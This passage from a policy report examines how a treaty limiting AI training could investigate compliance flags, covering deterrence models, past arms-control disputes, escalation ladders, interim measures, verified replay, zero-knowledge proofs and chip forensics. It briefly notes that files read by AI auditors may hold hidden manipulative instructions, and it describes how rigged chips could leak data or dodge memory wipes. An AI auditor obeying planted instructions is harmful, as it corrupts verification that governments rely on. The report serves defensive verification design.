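In that model, a state that complies without causing an alarm gains and loses nothing. A false alarm costs it F. Undetected cheating brings a gain, G, while getting caught costs C, which is larger than F. The state prefers to comply when its expected loss from false alarms is smaller than its expected loss from cheating:

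−F × α > −C × (1 − β) + G × β.

Rearranged, the condition is (1 − β) × (C + G) > G + F × α. If the loss from getting caught is ten times the possible gain, and false alarms are rare, a detection probability above about 9 per cent is enough. The IAEA's low detection probability of 20 per cent can therefore still deter a state that fears the consequences.

False alarms also cause the verifier expense and diplomatic trouble. If the state were certain to comply, inspections could only produce false alarms, so the verifier would prefer not to inspect. The state could then cheat safely, which would give the verifier a reason to start inspecting again. Avenhaus shows that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the verifier inspects some of the time and the state cheats some of the time.

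For example, suppose the false-alarm rate α is 1 per cent and an inspection detects a violation 20 per cent of the time. Each side loses one unit from a false alarm. The state gains one unit from undetected cheating and loses ten if caught, while the verifier loses 20 units more from an undetected violation than from a detected one. The verifier then inspects about 46 per cent of the time, and the state cheats about once in 400 opportunities. The verifier can't eliminate this remaining cheating by changing how often it inspects.

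The outcome changes if the verifier can commit first. It always inspects, announces its false-alarm probability, and convinces the state that it will act on every alarm. The state then complies if the test is strict enough, so the verifier does best with the lowest false-alarm probability that still deters cheating. In the table of daily thresholds, if the penalty is ten times the gain from cheating and a violation lasts one day, the verifier sets the alarm at 11 flags. The detection probability is then 14 per cent, and an honest site has a false alarm once in 44 years. If the penalty were only twice the gain, the verifier would have to set the alarm at nine flags, and each honest site would have a false alarm every 2.4 years.

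Since the state complies in this equilibrium, every alarm is false. The verifier must still investigate each one as if it might be real, because the state complies only if it expects the verifier to do so. If the verifier began dismissing alarms because all the earlier ones had been false, the state would no longer have a reason to comply.

The model also assumes that an investigation eventually separates false alarms from real violations, since the two have different consequences for the state. If a framed or unlucky state suffers the full penalty for cheating, it has less to lose by cheating, so larger penalties deter only if the treaty can also clear innocent states. With α at 5 per cent and the penalty at ten times the gain, punishing innocent states in full raises the required detection probability from 9.5 to 13.6 per cent.

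### Whether states could keep the commitment

Governments would often have good reasons to ignore an alarm. After several expensive investigations that found only faulty chips, officials would expect the next one to find the same. The alarm might also arrive during trade negotiations or a military crisis, when neither leader wants another dispute. If the verifier ignored an alarm, the prover would notice and might reasonably expect it to ignore the next one.

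Opponents of the treaty could also use an alarm to demand penalties before anyone had investigated it. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents can exploit uncertainty to demand ever more assurance. A credible commitment must therefore both guarantee a response and limit it.

The most practical method is to commit to an investigation rather than a punishment. If the first response is modest and starts automatically, a government needs little political courage to allow it. A technical body with its own budget would have less reason to skip an inquiry than a president who needs a trade agreement. A shared record of alarms and responses would let the prover see that the verifier had acted on earlier alarms, so even investigations of false alarms would help deter cheating. But states could still block the technical body's access or withdraw from the treaty.

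Past treaties offer limited evidence that states will accept such automatic procedures. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving credit for access and for inspections that start automatically. START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), both nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although the weapons it bans are also extremely dangerous.

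Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had similar reasons and abilities to demand strict verification. That is mildly encouraging for a treaty between two leading AI powers, but less so if one has a large lead. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. They measure what a treaty provides for, not whether governments acted on every alarm. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranked fourth, at 48.82, and the United States later withdrew from it.

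### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how many investigations they will tolerate, and a disagreement over that number contributed to the failure of a nuclear treaty. From 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but experts could not always tell them from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious events. Whenever the event was an earthquake, the inspectors would in effect be investigating a false alarm on Soviet territory.

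Early estimates suggested a heavy burden. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* mentions perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year. American negotiators at first tried to base the number of inspections on the number of unexplained events. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, one negotiator describes a formula of one inspection for every five events. Soviet scientists had claimed at most 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections.

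Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that more would be "tantamount to spying", according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that his government also objected to linking the number of inspections to seismic events at all. The United States had earlier opposed a quota "based on a purely political decision", according to the background paper *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*.

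Both sides changed their numbers during the talks. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union countered with three, an offer it withdrew in 1961. In December 1962, Khrushchev wrote that he would accept what he believed was an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had said eight to ten. The conversations had been informal, with no interpreter. By February 1963, the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

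That month, the American arms control chief William Foster expected 40 to 50 unidentified and suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records his view that other information might rule out up to half. If 25 remained and one was a secret test, seven inspections chosen at random would have a 28 per cent chance of finding it, and three would have a 12 per cent chance, assuming inspectors always recognised a test when they visited. If three of the 25 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 65 per cent with seven inspections and 33 per cent with three.

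Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but statistics did not show that seven were enough or that three were too few. Whether a number was enough depended on how much a secret test would benefit the Soviet Union, how much exposure would harm it, and how much an inspector might learn about unrelated military sites. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

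The number of inspections was one of several obstacles. The American delegation told the ENDC, the eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva, that its proposal of seven depended on particular inspection arrangements. The two sides also disagreed about automatic seismic stations. In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused all inspections. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

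An AI treaty could also set an annual quota for investigations, which the parties could choose using the fault statistics. With 100 sites and an alarm at 11 flags a day, random faults would cause about two investigations a year, so a quota of seven would leave some room. With an alarm at ten flags, they would cause about ten investigations a year, and the verifier would probably use up the quota before the year ended. At either threshold, a single bad update could exhaust the quota in a day, so the parties would need to count alarms with a shared cause as one investigation. They would also need to reserve some investigations for late in the year. Otherwise, a prover could stage harmless failures until the verifier had used its quota, then begin the forbidden work.

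## The escalation ladder from automatic recheck to formal dispute

An escalation ladder is an agreed sequence of steps that follow a flag, each requiring more disclosure than the last. The lower steps have to settle almost every flag. If each of the example fleet's 250 GPU and memory failures a day caused a flag, the state would have about 91,000 flags a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would allow at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country. The lower steps would therefore have to resolve at least 99.98 per cent of the flags.

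Cankaya leaves the steps open, so the ladder described here combines some steps from Cankaya's design, the MIRI draft and the treaty on chemical weapons. Assumptions fill the gaps, and the table of steps marks them.

### Dispute provisions in AI proposals

The MIRI draft would ban AI training above 10^24 operations and place all but small groups of chips under a Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council would make political decisions, and its members would at first, and perhaps permanently, be the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

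Under the draft's Article XI, any member can raise a concern about an ambiguous situation or a possible breach. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the answer does not settle the concern, the accuser can turn to the Council, which may ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. A state that the Council finds in violation may face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI hardware. The Council may also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

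This procedure starts when a government complains. The draft's article on monitoring chips has no separate procedure for a failed replay or a chip that stops reporting. It requires only that the operator power off the hardware if the technical body cannot get enough assurance from its current methods.

The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The Council approves inspections by consensus, and the articles on the Council, inspections and disputes do not exclude an accused member from the vote. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to shut down one of its own sites. The Council cannot be neutral in a dispute between its only two members, although MIRI describes it as a possible neutral arbitrator. The draft lets a state take Protective Actions on "credible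 evidence", which the Council reviews afterwards. If the accused state blocked the procedure, its accuser would have to accept the result or act alone.

MIRI's preliminary online version, *Article III*, also has a conference of all members that considers compliance matters reported by the Council. That would bring in states outside the dispute, although a deadlocked Council might never report to the conference.

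Other proposals focus on making compliance verifiable in the first place. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers verification tools, political trade-offs and types of agreement, but has no chapter on disputes. One scheme it describes includes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run confidential computations. Engineers could also use the data centre to examine disputed records. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn governance goals into checkable claims. They distinguish verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints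 on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited.

The essay in War on the Rocks comes closer to describing an escalation ladder. In its example, a jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring, then requests access to a site if the evidence suggests noncompliance. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

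### Clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article IX of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* is a more detailed model. A state with doubts about another's compliance should, whenever possible, first ask it directly. The other state has ten days to provide enough information to resolve the doubt, and must explain how the information does so. Requiring an explanation makes it harder to bury the question under irrelevant documents.

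The doubting state can instead send its request through the treaty's Executive Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward the request, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to forward the answer. This first exchange therefore takes at most 12 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have a group of experts examine all the available information and write a factual report. A state that is still dissatisfied can request a special session of the Council. If its doubt is urgent or remains unresolved after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the treaty's members.

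These deadlines would be long for computing. In 60 days, the example site could perform about 2.1×10^25 operations, as many as Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4. The MIRI draft cites the ten-day limit as its precedent but shortens it to five days, and says even that may be too long.

A state can also skip clarification and request a challenge inspection immediately. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its members, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

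MIRI modelled its inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. MIRI's draft instead requires everyone's consent. A two-member council cannot copy the older rule, which bars both parties to the dispute from voting, because nobody would be left to vote. A US-China treaty would need either outside members to vote on inspections or inspections that start automatically when the earlier steps fail.

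### The steps

| Step | Trigger | Time limit | What is disclosed | Who decides | What ends the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic retest | Any flag | 1 hour (assumed) | Nothing new | Software approved by both sides | A pass, with no gap in the records |
| 2. Operator's explanation | Failed retest or a gap | 24 hours (assumed) | Error code, part, software version | Technical body's engineer | The account matches earlier commitments |
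| 3. Replay of the record | Inadequate explanation | 3 days (assumed) | A result in an agreed format | Both sides' computers (Cankaya) | Both reproduce the record and find no breach |
| 4. Joint technical review | Failed replay, site alarm or exhausted fault budget | 7 days (assumed) | Logs, custody records and suspect parts, to named experts | Experts from both sides and a third state | An agreed technical cause |
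| 5. Clarification between governments | No agreed cause | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to answer (MIRI's draft) | A formal written account | The requesting government | It accepts the answer |
| 6. Challenge inspection | Inadequate answer or urgent evidence | Access within 24 hours (MIRI's draft) | The site, with unrelated secrets hidden | Automatic unless outside members stop it (adapted from the OPCW treaty) | The inspectors' report answers the suspicion |
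| 7. Treaty body | Refused inspection or disputed report | 14 days (assumed) | The full file, to its members | Members not party to the dispute (assumed) | A finding, or a decision that the case is unresolved |

In the automatic retest, the verifier sends a chip a new random number to sign, or the evaluation environment loads a second stored copy of a damaged record. A pass shows only that the device works now, so the operator still has to account for what a chip did during 50 minutes of silence. Every flag should count towards the fault budget even if the retest succeeds. Otherwise, a rigged computer could leak one bit with each deliberate fault and then pass the retest.

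The operator's explanation should be specific enough for the technical body to check. Rather than citing "hardware trouble", it should give details such as a memory fault on a particular chip, the error code and the time, which the technical body can compare with a log whose hash the operator handed over before the flag. Honest engineers often get the first diagnosis wrong, so the operator should be able to correct its account. Each version should carry a date so that the technical body can see whether the account changes whenever new evidence appears, which would be suspicious.

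A replay can take longer. Meta's engineers took between several hours and several days to investigate each case of corrupted data, and three days would be enough for many such cases. If a chip has stopped reporting, the technical body would check its location and electricity use instead.

The joint technical review brings in engineers before diplomats. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the expert group comes in after the accused government has answered, but innocent chip failures are much more common than accusations against chemical plants. A government that has publicly denied a violation may also find it awkward to accept a different technical explanation later. However, engineers could bury an embarrassing case, so the technical body should notify both governments when a review opens. The experts' conclusion should include a testable prediction. If they blame a faulty update, for example,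 removing it should stop the failures.

Some flags should start higher up the ladder. If both sides' computers have returned a noncompliant verdict, a retest adds little, so the case can go straight to the joint review. A missing record can also go straight there. If a whole site goes silent, the case should skip the lower steps too, because it calls for a visit within hours.

A case that uses every deadline in full takes about 17 days to reach an on-site inspection. In that time, the site could perform 5.9×10^24 operations, almost six times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. Shorter deadlines would help, but honest engineers need some time to find a fault. The treaty therefore also needs interim measures, which restrict the site during the investigation.

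### Interim measures while a flag is open

The least burdensome measure is an order to preserve records. It could begin automatically when a retest fails, and it would forbid the operator from deleting stored traffic or discarding the suspect part. The operator would also hash the contents of the chips' memory, and should do so before anyone cuts the power, because a chip loses its working memory when it shuts down. An innocent operator would face only storage costs and some inconvenience, but the order does not stop forbidden work.

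Another option is to let work continue under closer observation. If the verifier normally checks one workload in a thousand, it could check one in ten at the flagged site, which would give it a 99 per cent chance of sampling at least one of 44 forbidden workloads. Since the site has 1 per cent of the fleet's chips, these checks would require about as much capacity as the verifier normally uses for the whole fleet. The treaty could also prevent large files from leaving the building, so that inspectors could still find a forbidden model there. An innocent developer would lose time but keep the work.

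Reducing the site's network capacity is meant to stop training while letting the chips keep serving users. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, but answering requests usually requires much less communication. MIRI's draft would let the technical body restrict the connections between chips for this reason. Suppose that at every training step, each server has to send two bytes for each of a model's 30 billion parameters, or 480 gigabits in total. A typical H100 server with 3,200 gigabits per second of network capacity can send this in 0.15 seconds. At 25 gigabits per second, it needs about 19 seconds.

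Developers can reduce the efficiency lost to a slower network by exchanging updates less often. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a slower network would not prevent a violation. It would also not stop forbidden use of an existing model, and it would halt legal training along with illegal training.

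The most drastic measure is to freeze the whole site. In a related provision, the MIRI draft would let the technical body pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities. The draft would also require a state that discovered a run above the limit to halt it until the technical body approved its resumption.

Whether a freeze is worthwhile depends on how likely the site is to be guilty. Let p be the probability of a violation, H the harm done by each day of forbidden work, and S the daily cost of stopping an innocent site. A freeze does more good than harm on average if

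p × H > (1 − p) × S.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day. In the earlier example of a monthly test, the probability of a violation after a single alarm was 8.3 per cent. A freeze would then be worthwhile only if a day of forbidden work did more than about $5.3 million of harm. A second, independent alarm raised the probability to 89 per cent, which would lower that threshold to about $60,000 a day.

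A milder measure, such as restricting the network, can be justified earlier. If it cost an innocent site 10 per cent as much as a freeze and prevented 90 per cent of the harm, it would be worthwhile after the first alarm for any harm above about $590,000 a day. Both percentages are assumptions, and they would be much more realistic for a site that mainly serves users than for one that trains models.

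The harm is the hardest quantity to estimate. MIRI's researchers believe that forbidden training could lead to human extinction, so they would accept a freeze based on very weak evidence. A government that joined the treaty mainly to restrain a competitor might estimate the harm to be much lower. The rental price also leaves out some of the effects on an innocent state, such as the interruption of a hospital's software or a military system. The parties would have to settle in advance which alarms justify which measures, because they are unlikely to agree once one of them has a site under suspicion.

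Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes what can happen without an agreed procedure, even within one country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned only on 30 June. The company said the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Rasser adds that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated the technical claims behind the order.

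An interim measure under a treaty should state the question the prover must answer. It could expire after, say, seven days unless the technical body confirmed that the question was still open. The clock would stop while the prover withheld evidence it owed, since a guilty state could otherwise wait for the restrictions to lapse. A state might still raise alarms to shut down a rival's site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council considers whether a state that abuses its right to an inspection should pay some of the costs, and an AI treaty could extend that rule to states that abuse freezes.

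### Krasnoyarsk and the consultative commissions

Washington and Moscow handled disputes under their nuclear treaties through commissions of diplomats and experts, without an outside judge. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, provided for the Standing Consultative Commission. American and Soviet delegations met there in private to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations. The commission could not inspect sites or impose decisions.

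Consultation between the United States and the Soviet Union worked fairly well in the 1970s. The United States asked about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold missiles, and eventually accepted the explanation that they were launch-control posts. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States later made the shelters smaller. Because the talks were private, a government could change its behaviour without admitting a breach.

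The commission could not settle the dispute over a large radar that American satellites discovered under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also made counter-accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

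American members of Congress visited the unfinished radar in September 1987, and the Soviet Union suspended construction the following month, four years after the discovery. In 1988, the United States said it could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar existed. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar violated the existing treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

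Both sides agreed from the start on the radar's existence and location. They disagreed about its purpose, which satellite pictures could not prove. An AI dispute could take the same form if both sides accepted that a workload had run, but one called it permitted safety research and the other forbidden training. A replay would not resolve that disagreement. The case also shows the value of an early interim measure, because halting construction in 1983 would have left much less to argue about.

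New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that normally met at least twice a year. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the United States had made certain bombers and submarine missile launchers incapable of nuclear use. The commission never resolved the complaint, but inspections continued until the COVID-19 pandemic, and the parties extended the treaty in 2021.

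The commission then stopped meeting. In November 2022, Russia postponed a session in Cairo just before it was due to start. The United States declared in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the session, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by starting the next step automatically if a party misses a meeting. That would prevent delay within the procedure, but no procedural rule can keep a state from leaving the treaty.

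### Cases that end unresolved

Cankaya requires the investigation to end in a finding of either "technical error, or malice". That is sensible for the lower steps, where engineers can often repair a part and watch the failures stop, but too strict to apply to the whole ladder. Some faulty chips never repeat their errors, and a skilled insider can leave the same evidence as a guilty government. The parties may also agree on every fact but find that the rule is unclear and needs amending.

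If the procedure allows only two findings, error or malice, a default rule will decide the cases that the evidence cannot. Suppose 100 disputes reach the treaty body, and the evidence leaves 20 of them open, half of which are real violations. Calling all 20 errors would clear ten violators, while calling them malice would condemn ten innocent states. A third outcome, "unresolved", avoids both mistakes, but violators then no longer have to prove their innocence and need only destroy enough evidence to prevent a finding.

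An unresolved case should have consequences that an honest state can tolerate. The prover might have to replace the suspect devices, accept more frequent audits for a year and delete the disputed output. If the prover withheld the missing evidence without good reason, the treaty body should record a procedural breach instead of an unresolved case.

The treaty body should also count each state's unresolved cases. Suppose 10 per cent of an honest state's serious cases end unresolved, compared with 60 per cent of a cheater's. Each unresolved case then multiplies the odds that the state is cheating by six. If the initial probability of cheating was one in 1,000, three unresolved cases in a row would raise it to about 18 per cent, and four to 56 per cent. This assumes the cases are independent, so four failures caused by the same defective archive should count as one.

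Verifiers could misuse an "unresolved" verdict too. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation might call every difficult case unresolved, which would again make cheating worthwhile. To prevent this, the rules could require the treaty body to state what evidence was missing, who had controlled it and when it would revisit the case.

A later examination may succeed where the first one failed. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can challenge old hashes for as long as the prover keeps the records behind them, and newer software can screen those records for patterns that earlier software missed. A violator would therefore have to anticipate future methods of analysis as well as current ones. This works only if the treaty requires the prover to preserve the records of an unresolved case for years and counts their loss against the prover.

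## Examining a flagged chip without exposing the model

A joint technical review may need to examine the flagged chip, but the prover has good reason to refuse. When an Nvidia H100 runs a language model, much of its 80 gigabytes of memory holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), and some of the rest holds users' text. Traces of a forbidden computation would be in the same memory, so anyone able to search it for evidence could also copy the model.

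Investigators can reduce the risk of exposing the model by checking what the chip computed separately from whether anyone altered it. They can learn what it computed without touching it, because another machine can repeat a recorded computation. They can look for alterations after the prover has wiped the chip's memory.

### One record in the evaluation environment

Suppose the flag concerns a single answer from a language model. The verifier challenges the prover by sending the hashes of the disputed record into the evaluation environment, which in Cankaya's design could be as small as three server racks. The challenge travels through a data diode, which is a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The prover also monitors the link through optical splitters, so it would notice any signal coming back out.

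The prover then supplies the traffic behind those hashes, its manifest, and the settings needed to repeat the computation. These settings include details of the software and the batch, the type of chip, and how the operator divided the work among chips. The batch size is the only setting that changes during normal operation, so the operator has to log only that number continually.

Each side's computer hashes the record and compares the result with the commitment. A state might still claim that its rival knows how to produce two records with the same hash. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes a system for tracking warheads, addresses similar distrust with "dual-trust hash combiners". An AI treaty could likewise have the taps hash every record with two functions, one chosen by each side, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

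The next step is to rerun the computation. This requires powerful AI chips, which are too complex for even their owners to trust completely. Cankaya therefore gives each side a simple, secure computer called an instructor and a fast, untrusted one called an executor. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so a rigged executor can't pass the test by copying it. The instructor then compares the two outputs itself.

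If the outputs match, screening software checks whether the job was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the text shows a forbidden use. Checking the list is mechanical, but deciding whether a use is forbidden takes judgment, and Cankaya suggests giving that task to AI inspectors. One protocol he cites, Agentic Witnessing, lets an AI auditor read private files but limits its answers to "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The files might contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the auditor, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem.

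If the computers reach the same verdict, the result leaves through equipment controlled by the prover. This equipment converts the light signal into an electrical one and back, and can delay it by a random amount, to remove any messages that a rigged device might have hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier's computer receives a copy of the outgoing signal, so it can check that the prover has not changed the verdict.

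### What a failed case discloses

If the prover cannot produce a matching record, the verifier learns which hashes failed but nothing about their contents. If a noncompliant verdict identifies the suspicious hashes, the verifier would also know when the forbidden work took place and roughly how much traffic it involved, because the verifier noted when each hash arrived. That is enough to open a case, but the treaty body would not know what the model had been doing.

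A failed replay is harder to keep confidential because engineers want to see where the results diverged. One possible method is refereed delegation, which *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists among the alternatives to cryptographic proofs. In a common version, two computers that disagree compare hashes of their results halfway through the computation. If the hashes match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They then repeat the comparison within that half. A computation of a trillion steps needs about 40 comparisons, after which a simple device can perform the one disputed step.

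All of this can happen inside the evaluation environment, and the experts may need to see only a few numbers. The method requires both computers to perform the steps in the same order. It shows which computer made the error but not why, because a single wrong number could come from a defective circuit or sabotage.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace much of the evaluation environment. The prover would commit to a model's weights, then prove that this model produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights. None of the verifier's devices would handle the prover's secrets, so a rigged device could not leak them.

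The obstacle has been the amount of computation a proof requires. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, using arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. The paper also compiles the overheads that developers have reported. Solberg's Sable and FlashProve, both from November 2026, show how quickly these overheads are falling. The AI company Anthropic released FlashProve with academic and industry partners. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve can process about 110 tokens a second on one H100. That still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

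| System | What it proves | Reported time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens, 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens, 400-billion-parameter model using 17 billion per token | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | Yes |

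The systems ran on different GPUs with different security settings, so the comparison is rough, but the speedup matters for random audits. Cankaya estimated that zkLLM could produce about 108 proofs per GPU per day. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could produce about 9,300 proofs a day, each covering 1,024 tokens. The 300 clean checks needed to rule out a forbidden share above 1 per cent would then take 47 minutes.

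FlashProve is a research prototype. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and does not hide the model's architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

The most serious limit for investigating a flag is that these systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. AI companies normally use floating-point numbers, which produce rounding differences. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of one model agreed with the ordinary version on the most likely token at only 86.3 per cent of positions. For FlashProve, Anthropic reports disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of text. If a chip had run the ordinary version, a correct proof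 about the whole-number version could therefore contradict an honest record. To avoid this, the prover would have to use the whole-number version from the start. Cankaya describes reproducing the original rounding inside a proof as an open problem.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving the fine-tuning steps in the table takes about 1,000 times as long as running them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that limits on training computation still depend on self-reporting because no technical method for verifying training exists. According to Xia and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor, rather than proving every training step. This would not show how much computation the training used, which many proposed treaties would limit.

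When a zero-knowledge proof fails, the verifier learns only that the prover did not supply a valid proof. This protects the secret but leaves the cause unknown. A proof about declared work also cannot show what else a chip did or whether someone altered it. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore look more useful for routine audits, where they could prevent many disputes, than for examining a flagged chip.

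### Wiping the memory

Before anyone removes the chip, the operator should preserve its logs and hash its memory, as the interim measures require. The operator should also copy the memory to a sealed drive that stays on site and that only the evaluation environment may read. The prover can then wipe the chip.

An ordinary delete command would not be enough, because an altered chip could report that it had deleted the model while keeping it. Cankaya proposes filling the entire memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then having the chip return the values stored at random locations. Memory full of random data has no room for the model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred AI chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the servers' storage drives would take hours.

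The chance of catching hidden data follows the same formula as in random audits. A chip that kept old data in 0.8 of its 80 gigabytes would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 questions. If the chip kept only one megabyte, reaching the same probability would take about 240,000 questions. A megabyte is far too little to hold a large model but enough for secret keys or a long document.

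The chip could also evade the wipe by sending the random data to another server and fetching each answer when needed. Cankaya estimates that each fetch would take one or two microseconds, compared with 70 to 200 nanoseconds from local memory. The difference should be measurable, but he knows of no demonstration that a timing test can distinguish the memories of two servers. Investigators intend to remove the chip anyway, so they can avoid this problem by disconnecting it from the network before the wipe.

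Wiping the chip's memory can also destroy evidence. An intruder's program may have existed only in working memory, and a defect may appear only with the data present at the time of the fault. A copy made before the wipe preserves the data but not the electrical state of the memory cells. Making the copy also relies on the suspect chip to read out its own memory, so a rigged chip could have left the evidence out.

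The wipe should leave the firmware intact, because signs of tampering in it may be the evidence investigators are looking for. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware could falsify its own measurements, so examiners may have to read it directly from the circuits that store it. Storage drives may have hidden capacity that a wipe doesn't reach, so the simplest solution is to keep them on the site.

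### Opening the chip

Both sides would seal the wiped chip and take it to a jointly run laboratory. The examiners would start with non-destructive tests, such as comparing the chip's speed, power use and electromagnetic emissions with those of reference chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for detecting false claims about a chip's performance. The two sides could choose the reference chips at random from the same production batch, so that neither could substitute a specially prepared one. But if a saboteur had altered the whole batch, the suspect chip would match the reference chips.

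A protective casing may make a flagged chip harder to examine. Petrie and Aarne describe casings with sensors that detect an attempt to open them and erase the chip's data and keys. A battery can keep the sensors running after someone disconnects the chip. In some designs, the casing would also send a destructive voltage through the chip or ignite a reactive material on its surface. That would protect the model but could ruin the circuits examiners want to see. In another design, the chip derives its secret key from the physical properties of the casing, so opening the casing destroys the key. Examiners should therefore have the chip sign one last message before they open the casing.

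To inspect the circuits, technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the approved design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues note that examiners could save time by exposing a different layer in each of many copies of the same chip. That would work for checking a whole product line, but an alteration in a flagged chip may exist nowhere else. The examiners would have to destroy each of its layers to reach the next, and if they damaged one, they could not start over on another copy. They could shorten the work by examining only the part of the chip that performs security checks.

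Photographs can reveal very small changes. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues published a test on four chips, using 40 small differences they had introduced between the design files and the manufactured circuits. Their comparison found 37 of the 40. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. The comparison also reported about 500 false differences among 1.5 million circuit cells. At that rate, a chip with 100 million cells would have about 33,000 false differences to check. The latest AI chips also have much smaller features than any chip in the test.

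Changes to the impurities in the silicon are harder to find, but Cankaya may be too pessimistic about detecting them. In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues distinguished such altered transistors under electron and ion microscopes. But they examined a small circuit, and searching billions of transistors for an unknown change would be a much larger task.

The examination would also provide only limited evidence of guilt. An altered circuit would show that someone had tampered with the chip, but not who did it or whether the change caused the flag. Even if the circuit were unaltered, an attack that used only software would still be possible. The manufacturer would have secrets to protect as well as the model's owner, because the photographs would show the chip's design to experts from a rival state.

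### How an investigation can leak secrets

The fault budget limits how often a rigged computer can leak data by deliberately disagreeing with the others. But ten faults can carry more than ten bits, because the computer can also choose which comparisons fail.

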